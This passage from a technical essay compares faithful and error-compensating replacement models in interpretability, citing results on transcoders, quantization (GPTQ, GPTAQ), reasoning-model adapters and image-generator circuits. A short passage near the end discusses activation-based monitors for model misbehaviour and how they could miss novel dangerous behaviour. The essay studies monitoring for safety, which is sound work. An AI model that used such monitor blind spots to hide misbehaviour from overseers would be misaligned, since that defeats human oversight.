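So the two positions differ less if "new inputs" include changes made inside the network. Someone who plans to edit or disable part of a model needs to predict the effects of doing so, even if the model only receives familiar text. The positions still differ for someone who wants to know whether a model took a particular intermediate step, for example whether it worked out an answer or recalled it. An explanation that skips the step is wrong for that purpose even if it predicts every output.

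Another reader asked whether the shortcut matters if a one-layer CLT can solve the task. Lange replied that the purpose of a CLT is to show how the original network solved the task, and that no one-layer CLT can do that for a two-step circuit. His reply is hard to dispute for a network built to have two steps, but in a language model, researchers would first have to establish how many steps there are.

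### Neurons against transcoders

In a trained language model nobody knows the true mechanism, so researchers compare replacements with several indirect measures. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* shows how much the winner depends on the measure. The paper keeps only 32 to 128 neurons per MLP on each token, and in the simplest version a trained matrix corrects their output $y$:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b .$$

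These corrected neurons did better than transcoders on KL divergence but worse on FVU. The replacement score measures how much of an attribution graph avoids error nodes. At 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons, but the paper's own TopK transcoders did not.

The measures also disagree among transcoders, such as those for Gemma 3 4B in the table. FVU and Jacobian similarity are for layer 22. The KL divergences are too large to come from replacing one layer, so they presumably come from copies of the model with every MLP replaced.

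| Transcoder | FVU | KL divergence | Jacobian similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32 active features | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Same, started from neurons' weights | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| Same, and trained to resemble small groups of neurons | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 |
| TopK, 64 active features | 0.166 | 0.77 | 0.276 |
| Google's, about 47 active features | 0.156 | 4.59 | 0.202 |
| Google's, about 154 active features | 0.106 | 1.23 | 0.296 |

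The first three rows have the same sparsity, yet each column puts them in a different order. The differences are small and could change with another training run. The gap between the fourth and fifth rows is much larger. Google's sparser transcoder has the slightly lower FVU and a KL divergence six times as high. (The FVU figures for Google's transcoders use a different target, the MLP's output after an extra normalisation, so a small difference from the others means little.)

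### How much the trained correction contributes

The neurons' better score on KL divergence may partly reflect how the matrices were trained. The matrices for all layers were trained jointly, with one loss for each layer's FVU and another for the KL divergence from the original model's output. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers and a stream of 2,560 numbers, the matrices contain more than 220 million trained weights. A later matrix could learn to cancel the errors of earlier layers.

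The transcoders apparently had no such training. The paper describes only reconstruction and sparsity losses for its own transcoders. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google trained its transcoders on squared error, then finetuned "a select few" SAEs and transcoders on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence. It doesn't identify which ones, so some of the baselines could have had this advantage, but probably most did not.

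Earlier results indicate how much finetuning or joint training can help. With one layer replaced, the short finetune in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* reduced an SAE's δ by up to half. With four layers replaced, the best δ of Bushnaq and colleagues' jointly trained PLTs was up to two thirds lower than that of PLTs trained one at a time. Similar training might let the transcoders match the neurons' KL divergence, unless the neurons' is less than about a third of the transcoders'.

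A second version of the correction suggests that compensation is not the main cause of the KL advantage. $W_{\text{recon}}$ reads only the output of the active neurons. The second version also reads the layer's full input, so it could cancel any inherited error that is linearly predictable from the stream. If the KL advantage came mostly from cancelling errors, this version should have had a clearly lower KL divergence, but it improved only FVU.

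Much of the improvement may come from repairing the damage caused by pruning. Gemma 3 normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so the pruned output regains its full length even if its direction is badly wrong. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$ have squared distance $2 - 2c$, which exceeds 1 when $c$ is below 0.5. The paper suggests that this normalisation is why uncorrected neurons had an FVU above 1, and notes that a trained correction can easily adjust for it.

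Two experiments that need little compute would settle most of this. Researchers could train the same kind of matrix, with the same losses, on the transcoders' output. They could also train the neurons' matrices on FVU alone and see how much of the KL advantage remains.

### Where the Jacobian match comes from

Comparing a transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's gives a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on output training. At a given token, the transcoder's Jacobian is the sum, over active features, of the outer product of each feature's decoder and encoder vectors. We can therefore examine which features account for its similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's Jacobian.

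The paper calls a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the same neuron's weights. Two thirds of the way through the network, neuron features made up 6 to 37% of the dictionary in Google's sparser transcoders for Gemma 3, depending on the model's size, but 58 to 83% of all feature activations. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone matched the MLP's Jacobian as well as the full transcoder did. All the other features together had a similarity of about 0.05 to the Jacobian.

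A similarity of 0.3 is less poor than it looks. A transcoder with 47 active features has a Jacobian of rank 47 at most, while the MLP's rank can be as high as 2,560. The best possible similarity for $L_0$ active features is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{j \le L_0} \sigma_j^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}} ,$$

where the $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of the MLP's Jacobian in decreasing order. Pruned neurons, which in late layers were 0.1 to 0.2 above the transcoders, already came most of the way to this ceiling.

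Those neurons were *uncorrected*, however. They beat transcoders on the Jacobian but have an FVU above 1 in Gemma 3 4B and a high KL divergence. The corrected version beats transcoders on KL divergence, but its extra matrix after each MLP changes the Jacobian, and the paper doesn't measure the new Jacobian. It therefore hasn't shown that any one replacement wins on both measures.

Like Olah's datapoint feature, the other features can improve reconstruction without matching the Jacobian, because a feature can give the right output for an input it detects and still respond wrongly when that input changes. Features for common word pairs may be a real example. The paper looked for features that detect 1,500 pairs such as "social security". For 76% of the pairs, the text that most strongly activated the best feature in Google's transcoder contained the pair, compared with none for the neurons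 of Gemma 3 4B. Datapoint features form when inputs are repeated often and exactly, as these pairs are.

The paper leaves open whether the model still represents word pairs through combinations of neurons. But the rate depended heavily on how the transcoder was trained. Two TopK transcoders for Qwen 3 4B detected the pairs about equally well, yet the rate was 22% for one trained with a loss that also scores smaller parts of the dictionary and 3% for a standard one. At least some of these features therefore seem to reflect the transcoder's training more than how the model works.

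The starting weights also affect which encoder a transcoder learns. In the paper, starting the encoder from neurons' weights instead of random ones raised the share of features whose encoder resembled a neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.5) from 11% to 92%. In the table, a similar change raised FVU only from 0.195 to 0.209. Two transcoders can therefore fit the same activations almost equally well with very different encoders, so a good fit is weak evidence that an encoder is right.

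The paper goes further and argues that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP. Its TopK transcoders support this, since only about 22,000 of a million features recurred in a second run with a different seed. That is close to the 20,480 you get by counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. But a transcoder using JumpReLU, which activates a feature only above a learned threshold, had about 67,000 recurring features and only 13,000 neuron features. Most of its recurring features therefore did not copy a neuron, and the paper doesn't explain what they represent.

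A case study of arithmetic also does not rule out a role for the other features. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. The paper found 87 transcoder features that write to the same directions as these neurons. It classed 63 as closely aligned with a neuron and 24 as less aligned, and removed their contributions from the original model's MLP output.

| Contributions removed | Accuracy on addition |
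|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| 24 less aligned features | No noticeable change |
| 63 closely aligned features | 75.2% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |

The paper concludes that the 24 are probably artefacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone had no effect. But removing them after the other 63 reduced performance by a further 45 percentage points. Their contributions seem to overlap with those of the closely aligned features, so the model performs much better without either group alone than without both. A test that removes only one group can therefore miss their combined effect, as with the paired components that Bushnaq and colleagues describe.

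## Which target suits which use

Compensation helps only while the errors it corrects are present, so its value depends on how the replacement model is used. Someone might run the whole replacement, put one part of it into the original model, or use it only to learn about the original. The replacement parts are exposed to different errors in each case, and sometimes to none.

### Changing the original's weights by hand

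A network with edited weights is the original network with one change. It contains no replaced layers, so there are no reconstruction errors to cancel. In the two-layer example, suppose a researcher tries to remove the effect of layer 2 by subtracting the replacement's slope from the layer's own. The faithful replacement has a slope of 0.5, and subtracting it leaves the correct output, $2x$. The compensating replacement has a slope of 2/3, so subtracting it leaves the layer with a slope of −1/6, and the network outputs $1.67x$.

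Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD, which splits the original weights into rank-one subcomponents, to try to make their four-layer language model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". Most colons don't begin an emoticon, so the edit couldn't simply put "o" after every colon. In the third layer, they found six MLP subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere, and they edited one of them.

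They kept the subcomponent's read direction $v$ and replaced its write direction $u$, which changes the weight matrix to

$$W' = W - (u + \alpha\,\hat{u}_o)\,v^{\top},$$

where $\hat{u}_o$ is the direction that makes the token "o" more likely and $\alpha$ sets the strength. (The sign is negative because $v^{\top}x$ is negative on emoticons for this subcomponent.) The edit clearly raised the probability of "o" where they wanted it.

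Side effects were measured by the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models, first on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and then on text in general. The manual edit was compared with LoRAs, which are small trained updates to the same weight matrix. Their training rewarded predicting "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalised changes to other predictions. A LoRA trained on 10 examples offered a better tradeoff than the manual edit near emoticons but not on text in general. One trained on 947 examples was better on both.

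Ordinary training therefore beat the manual edit once it had enough examples. The LoRAs had some help from VPD, because the researchers used the subcomponent to find the emoticons in the training text. They suggest manual edits may be useful where labelled examples are hard to get, or where someone needs to understand the edit. They also say they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

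The edit only weakly tests faithfulness. It used the subcomponent's read direction to detect emoticons and discarded the write direction, so any good emoticon detector in that layer might have worked as well.

Deleting a subcomponent tests more, because the result depends on what that subcomponent wrote. In the earlier bracket example, the original model predicts the closing bracket with probability 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues identified two MLP subcomponents that seemed to favour this bracket. Deleting one from the original model reduced the probability to 0.158, deleting the other to 0.243, and deleting both to 0.046. The model predicted other closing marks instead, such as a round bracket.

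These two subcomponents came from a graph of just 14, and that graph fails completely when an adversary chooses which of the model's remaining subcomponents to keep. An incomplete description can therefore be enough to find where to edit, but a researcher has to measure the edit's side effects in the original model because the description can't be used to predict them.

### Calculation, recall and new inputs

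A replacement model's matching output is no evidence of whether the original model calculated an answer or recalled it, because either route can produce the same output. In the software licence case, PLTs and a CLT suggested different routes to the same word. Sparse training also favours recall, because a single feature for a repeated input incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than several general ones. Olah notes that real models very likely do memorise some inputs, so such a feature in a transcoder isn't necessarily a mistake.

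Inputs close to the repeated one can help distinguish the two. Take Olah's layer that returns the absolute value of each coordinate, and the repeated input $p$, which is 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the memorising feature contributes $p\,\text{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$ and the three ordinary features are inactive on $p$, as in the earlier example where one of them computed $x_1 - x_2/2 - x_3/2$. This transcoder is exactly right on $p$. If the third coordinate falls to 0.5, the original layer returns $(1, 1, 0.5)$ in the first three coordinates, but the transcoder returns $(0.75, 0.75, 0.5)$, changing two coordinates that should have stayed the same.

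In a language model, a researcher can run the corresponding test by changing one number in a sum or one word in a familiar passage. If the transcoder's features wrongly predict how the original model's answer changes, the transcoder, rather than the original, probably memorized the answer. The researcher can also disturb the supposed intermediate result in the original model, which should change the answer if the model really calculates it from that result.

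Compensating for earlier errors can improve predictions of outputs on new text if the errors there resemble those in training. In the two-layer example, suppose the layer 1 replacement's shortfall differs from the $0.2x$ seen in training. When the whole copy runs, the compensating slope of 2/3 gives a better output than the faithful slope if the shortfall is more than about $0.105x$. Below that, the faithful slope is better, and with no shortfall its output is exactly right, while the compensating slope gives $3.33x$.

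Guo tested how well compensation for quantization errors carries over to new text. The test rounded the weights of two small language models, Pythia-160M and SmolLM2-135M, then corrected one weight matrix at a time for the errors of earlier layers, applying each correction at half strength. None of the corrections increased the matrix's output error on the tokens used to fit them. On other tokens, 11 or 12 of the 48 corrections in Pythia-160M increased it, depending on the text. In SmolLM2-135M, 19 of 210 increased it on Wikipedia articles and none did on a novel.

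A faithful description doesn't necessarily let researchers predict what a model will do. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the model's output from their attribution graphs alone. A graph records how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on one input, but not the function that connects them. To predict the output on a different input, a researcher would also need to know how the subcomponents combine at each nonlinear step.

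### A replacement that will itself run

A compressed model runs in place of the original, so its later layers can safely adapt to rounding errors from earlier layers.

*GPTAQ* comes close to a direct comparison of the two targets. It modifies GPTQ, a widely used method that rounds a network one layer at a time. Both methods give each layer the input it will receive from the layers already rounded. With $X$ for that altered input, $\tilde X$ for the original input, $W$ for the original weights and $\hat W$ for the rounded ones, they minimise

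$$\text{GPTQ: } \lVert \hat W X - W X \rVert_F^2, \qquad \text{GPTAQ: } \lVert \hat W X - W \tilde X \rVert_F^2 .$$

GPTQ's target is what the original layer would output from the altered input, which is the faithful target. GPTAQ's target is what the original layer output in the original model, so the quantized layer also has to make up for earlier errors. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better. Activations are rounded to 4 bits throughout.

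| Model | GPTQ, 4-bit weights | GPTAQ, 4-bit weights | GPTQ, 2-bit weights | GPTAQ, 2-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.80 | 7.37 | 102 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.44 | 6.93 | 444 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.71 | 3.69 | 6.68 | 5.64 |

Compensation helps most where rounding does the most damage. It makes almost no difference to Llama 2 70B at 4 bits, where perplexity is already close to the original model's 3.32. In the paper's test with only the weights of Llama 2 13B rounded, to 3 bits, compensation lowered perplexity by only 0.01, from 5.42 to 5.41.

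Some of GPTAQ's advantage comes from rounding activations before weights, whereas the GPTQ baseline rounds weights first. When both methods rounded activations first, compensation still reduced the perplexity of Llama 3 8B from 7.78 to 7.36. But average accuracy on six reasoning tasks rose only from 68.6% to 69.6%, compared with a gain of 2.5 percentage points in the main comparison.

The paper also tested the two parts of GPTAQ's weight update separately. One part adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for rounding errors within the layer, as GPTQ does. The other compensates for errors from earlier layers. Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 9.91 with neither, 7.80 with the first alone, 7.97 with the second alone and 7.36 with both. Compensating for errors from earlier layers helped nearly as much as compensating for those within the layer.

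*Quantization Error Propagation* uses the same target and reports a broader set of results. By Guo's count, its correction improved perplexity in 53 of 60 published comparisons. The other seven were all at 2 bits, with perplexity above 1,000 with or without the correction. Applying the correction at full strength isn't always best, however. For Llama 2 7B at 3 bits, the paper reports a perplexity of 10.88 without the correction, 7.90 at half strength and 8.17 at full strength. It attributes the worse result at full strength to overfitting, which is a risk to expect when a correction is fitted to the errors on one set of text.

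Guo's tests at 4 bits suggest how large this risk is. Half-strength corrections fitted to Wikipedia articles reduced the perplexity of Llama 3 8B on a novel from 5.79 to 5.63. But choosing the strengths by the whole network's loss, instead of by each layer's output error, lowered the loss by 0.021 nats on the text used to choose them and raised it by 0.075 nats on the novel. On Qwen3-8B, though, choosing by the whole network's loss also did better on new text. Even someone who cares only about performance therefore needs to test the copy on text from a different source.

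Compensating layers are also specific to one copy, so an engineer who restores an early layer to full precision has to recalibrate the later ones.

A copy can even outperform the original. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* found that replacing MLPs in the image model CLIP sometimes improved its image classification accuracy. This is useful to someone who wants a better classifier, but it is a discrepancy for someone who wants to explain CLIP, because the copy must be giving different answers for some of the images.

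### Finding what matters to the output

Performance is also a reasonable target for finding which directions in the residual stream affect a model's predictions, which is the purpose of end-to-end SAEs. The resulting set of directions is sufficient for the output but may differ from the set the model normally uses. Comparing activations at later layers and training a second SAE from a different seed can reveal some of the cases where it does.

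The same reasoning applies to whole layers. The CLIP paper used its CLTs to score how much each layer contributes to the final representation of an image. Keeping only the four highest-scoring of the 12 layers preserved the original model's accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring layer reduced it substantially. This is good evidence about which contributions matter for classification, but it doesn't explain how the layers compute them.

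### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues' adapters make a base model's MLPs imitate those of a reasoning model. The adapters had to produce long answers without the reasoning model's help, and the researchers also wanted to read them as a description of what fine-tuning had changed.

The training loss reflects both aims. Let $h_\ell$ and $\hat h_\ell$ be the streams after layer $\ell$ in the original and the copy, $y$ and $\hat y$ their output distributions, and $M_{>\ell}$ and $\hat M_{>\ell}$ the remaining layers of each. Leaving out the coefficients, the loss is

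$$\text{KL}(y, \hat y) + \sum_\ell \frac{\lVert \hat h_\ell - h_\ell \rVert_2^2}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert_2^2} + \sum_\ell \Big[\text{KL}\big(y, M_{>\ell}(\hat h_\ell)\big) + \text{KL}\big(y, \hat M_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

plus a sparsity penalty. The first term rewards performance, the second rewards matching activations, and the bracketed terms are the bridging loss described earlier.

The bridging loss uses only 54 of the about 268 million ways to mix original and replaced layers in a 28-layer model. For any two neighbouring adapters, only two of those 54 arrangements include one without the other. The loss therefore penalises error cancellation between neighbouring layers much less than between distant ones.

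The copy performs well as a working model. Hu and colleagues trained adapters for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and for the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B. The larger copy nearly matched QwQ-32B's accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. The smaller copy was less accurate than its original, but so was a version with fully retrained MLPs and no sparsity requirement. Both of these smaller models were trained on transcripts written by QwQ-32B, so the smaller copy's lower accuracy probably comes more from the training data than from the adapters.

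Adding the adapter features raised the smaller model's average accuracy across four benchmarks from 46.5% to 55.2%, and its average response length from about 1,500 to 7,200 tokens. Long answers are a demanding test because each token the copy generates becomes part of its later input, so a copy that couldn't tolerate its own deviations would probably become incoherent.

The benchmark results support the claim that a sparse change to the MLPs, combined with the reasoning model's attention layers, is enough to produce much of the reasoning behaviour. They don't show that the copy solves the same problems as the original, or solves them in the same way.

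They also don't show that every adapter feature represents something that fine-tuning changed. Hu and colleagues say this is true by construction, but a feature that corrects another adapter's error would be an exception. One of their main conclusions is that much of what fine-tuning changed has little to do with the structure of reasoning. They base this on a language model's sorting of the features, which classed about 48% as ordinary language features, 37% as technical and only 9% as related to reasoning. However, some of the ordinary features might be corrections. Removing ordinary features from the copy did change its predictions, but removing corrections would have done so too.

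The best evidence about the reasoning model itself comes from Hu and colleagues, who traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these features from the copy more than halved its response length without reducing accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the original reasoning model also shortened its responses, with only a slight loss of accuracy. The original has no adapter errors, so correcting such errors can't explain this effect.

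### From similar images to circuits

*DifFRACT* justifies studying the circuits of its replacement model by comparing the model's output with the original's. It ran the image generator on 512 prompts with transcoders in place of 32 MLPs and without error nodes. The final latents, the arrays of numbers that a decoder turns into pictures, had a mean cosine similarity of 0.784 and a mean squared error of 0.479 relative to the original's. In ten example pairs, the pictures shared their composition, object placement and style, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The paper concludes that the transcoders are "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis".

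This inference is stronger because each transcoder learned separately to match its own MLP, using activations from the original model, so none could learn to cancel another's errors. In a jointly trained copy, the same similarity would be weaker evidence about the individual transcoders.

The figures are hard to interpret, though, without a comparison. At a cosine similarity of 0.784, about 39% of the squared length of the latents remains unmatched even after the best possible rescaling. The copy keeps the original attention layers and the 41 later blocks that the paper did not modify, and these may account for some of the similarity. Replacing the 32 MLPs with their average outputs would show how much. If that copy also produced similar images, the transcoders would be contributing little to the similarity.

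The circuits also come from a different version of the model. To trace them, *DifFRACT* adds error nodes, which make the latents almost identical to the original's. The more useful figure is how much of a traced feature's input comes from the error nodes. Earlier features supply 84% of the input that the paper seeks to explain for features in the part of the network that processes text, but only 46% for features in the part that processes images, where error nodes (including some for parts of the graph that the paper left out) supply 30%. The circuits therefore explain text features much better than image features, a difference that can't be seen in the copy's pictures.

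The paper's interventions are better evidence for the circuits. In these experiments, only the MLP containing the altered feature ran through its transcoder, and annotators judged the pictures without knowing what had changed. One graph traced a layer 12 feature for reflections mainly to a similar feature in layer 11, which suggested that the earlier feature might represent reflections more directly. Among pictures where the reflection faded or disappeared, the water or mirror stayed intact in 86% when the layer 11 feature was suppressed, compared with 38% for the layer 12 feature.

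Another experiment tried to correct the generator's tendency to draw stop signs, ladybirds and similar objects in red when the prompt asked for another colour. Suppressing a feature for red and three features chosen from its graph produced the requested colour in 82% of pictures. When the three were instead chosen by how often they were active together with the red feature, the figure was 77%, not a statistically significant difference. The features from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 14% of pictures against 22%, but when a vision-language model judged the same pictures, that gap shrank to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer significant.

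These interventions also multiplied feature activations by −30 in the reflection experiment and by −80 in the colour experiment, far outside the normal range. They show that the features can control the picture, but not how much the generator normally relies on them. The similar pictures show that the transcoders retain much of the information needed to draw an image, but evidence for any particular circuit has to come from its error nodes and its interventions.

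### What the research is for

How much faithfulness matters also depends on the purpose of the research. Olah argues that faithfulness is central to why mechanistic interpretability is worth doing, because the aim is to produce explanations that people can deeply trust. Olah divides worries about transcoders into two groups, faithfulness and simplicity. An unnecessarily complicated description makes a network harder to understand. An unfaithful description can be simple and accurate on familiar inputs but still be wrong about how the network works, so it may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

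Partial faithfulness may be enough for a specific use. Bushnaq and colleagues accept descriptions that omit circuits that matter only in extremely rare cases, because the description becomes much shorter and still predicts almost everything they care about.

Some uses may not need a faithful explanation. For example, developers might build a monitor that looks for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. They can test it on cases where they know whether the model misbehaved, and count the misbehaviours it catches and the false alarms it raises. If it does well on cases like those it will meet in use, they can accept it without knowing whether its account of the model is faithful. An explanation of a large model's mechanism is harder to evaluate because there is no comparable set of correct answers.

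Olah's concern still applies when a monitor is used on behaviour unlike its test cases, and some of the most dangerous behaviour may be of this kind. The monitor could miss such behaviour if it relies on a pattern that merely accompanied misbehaviour in the tests. Because good test results are least informative in these cases, this is where it would be most useful to know which mechanism the monitor responds to.

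The table matches each use to a target, a way of running the replacement and a check.

| Use | Better target | Suitable protocol | Check to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing weights by hand | Faithfulness | Single-layer | Make the edit in the original and measure changes on unrelated text |
| Telling calculation from recall | Faithfulness | Local replacement model, one prompt at a time | Disturb the supposed intermediate step in the original |
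| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | Faithfulness, unless errors stay similar | Error-propagating | Record predictions before running the original on unfamiliar inputs |
| Running a compressed model | Performance | Error-propagating | Measure loss on text from a different source than the calibration data |
| Finding directions that affect the output | Performance | One SAE, with the other layers frozen | Compare later activations and a second random seed |
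| Describing what fine-tuning changed | Both | Error-propagating, plus mixtures with original layers | Suppress the same features in the fine-tuned model |
| Tracing circuits in an image generator | Faithfulness | Local replacement model | Measure the error nodes' share and judge interventions blind |
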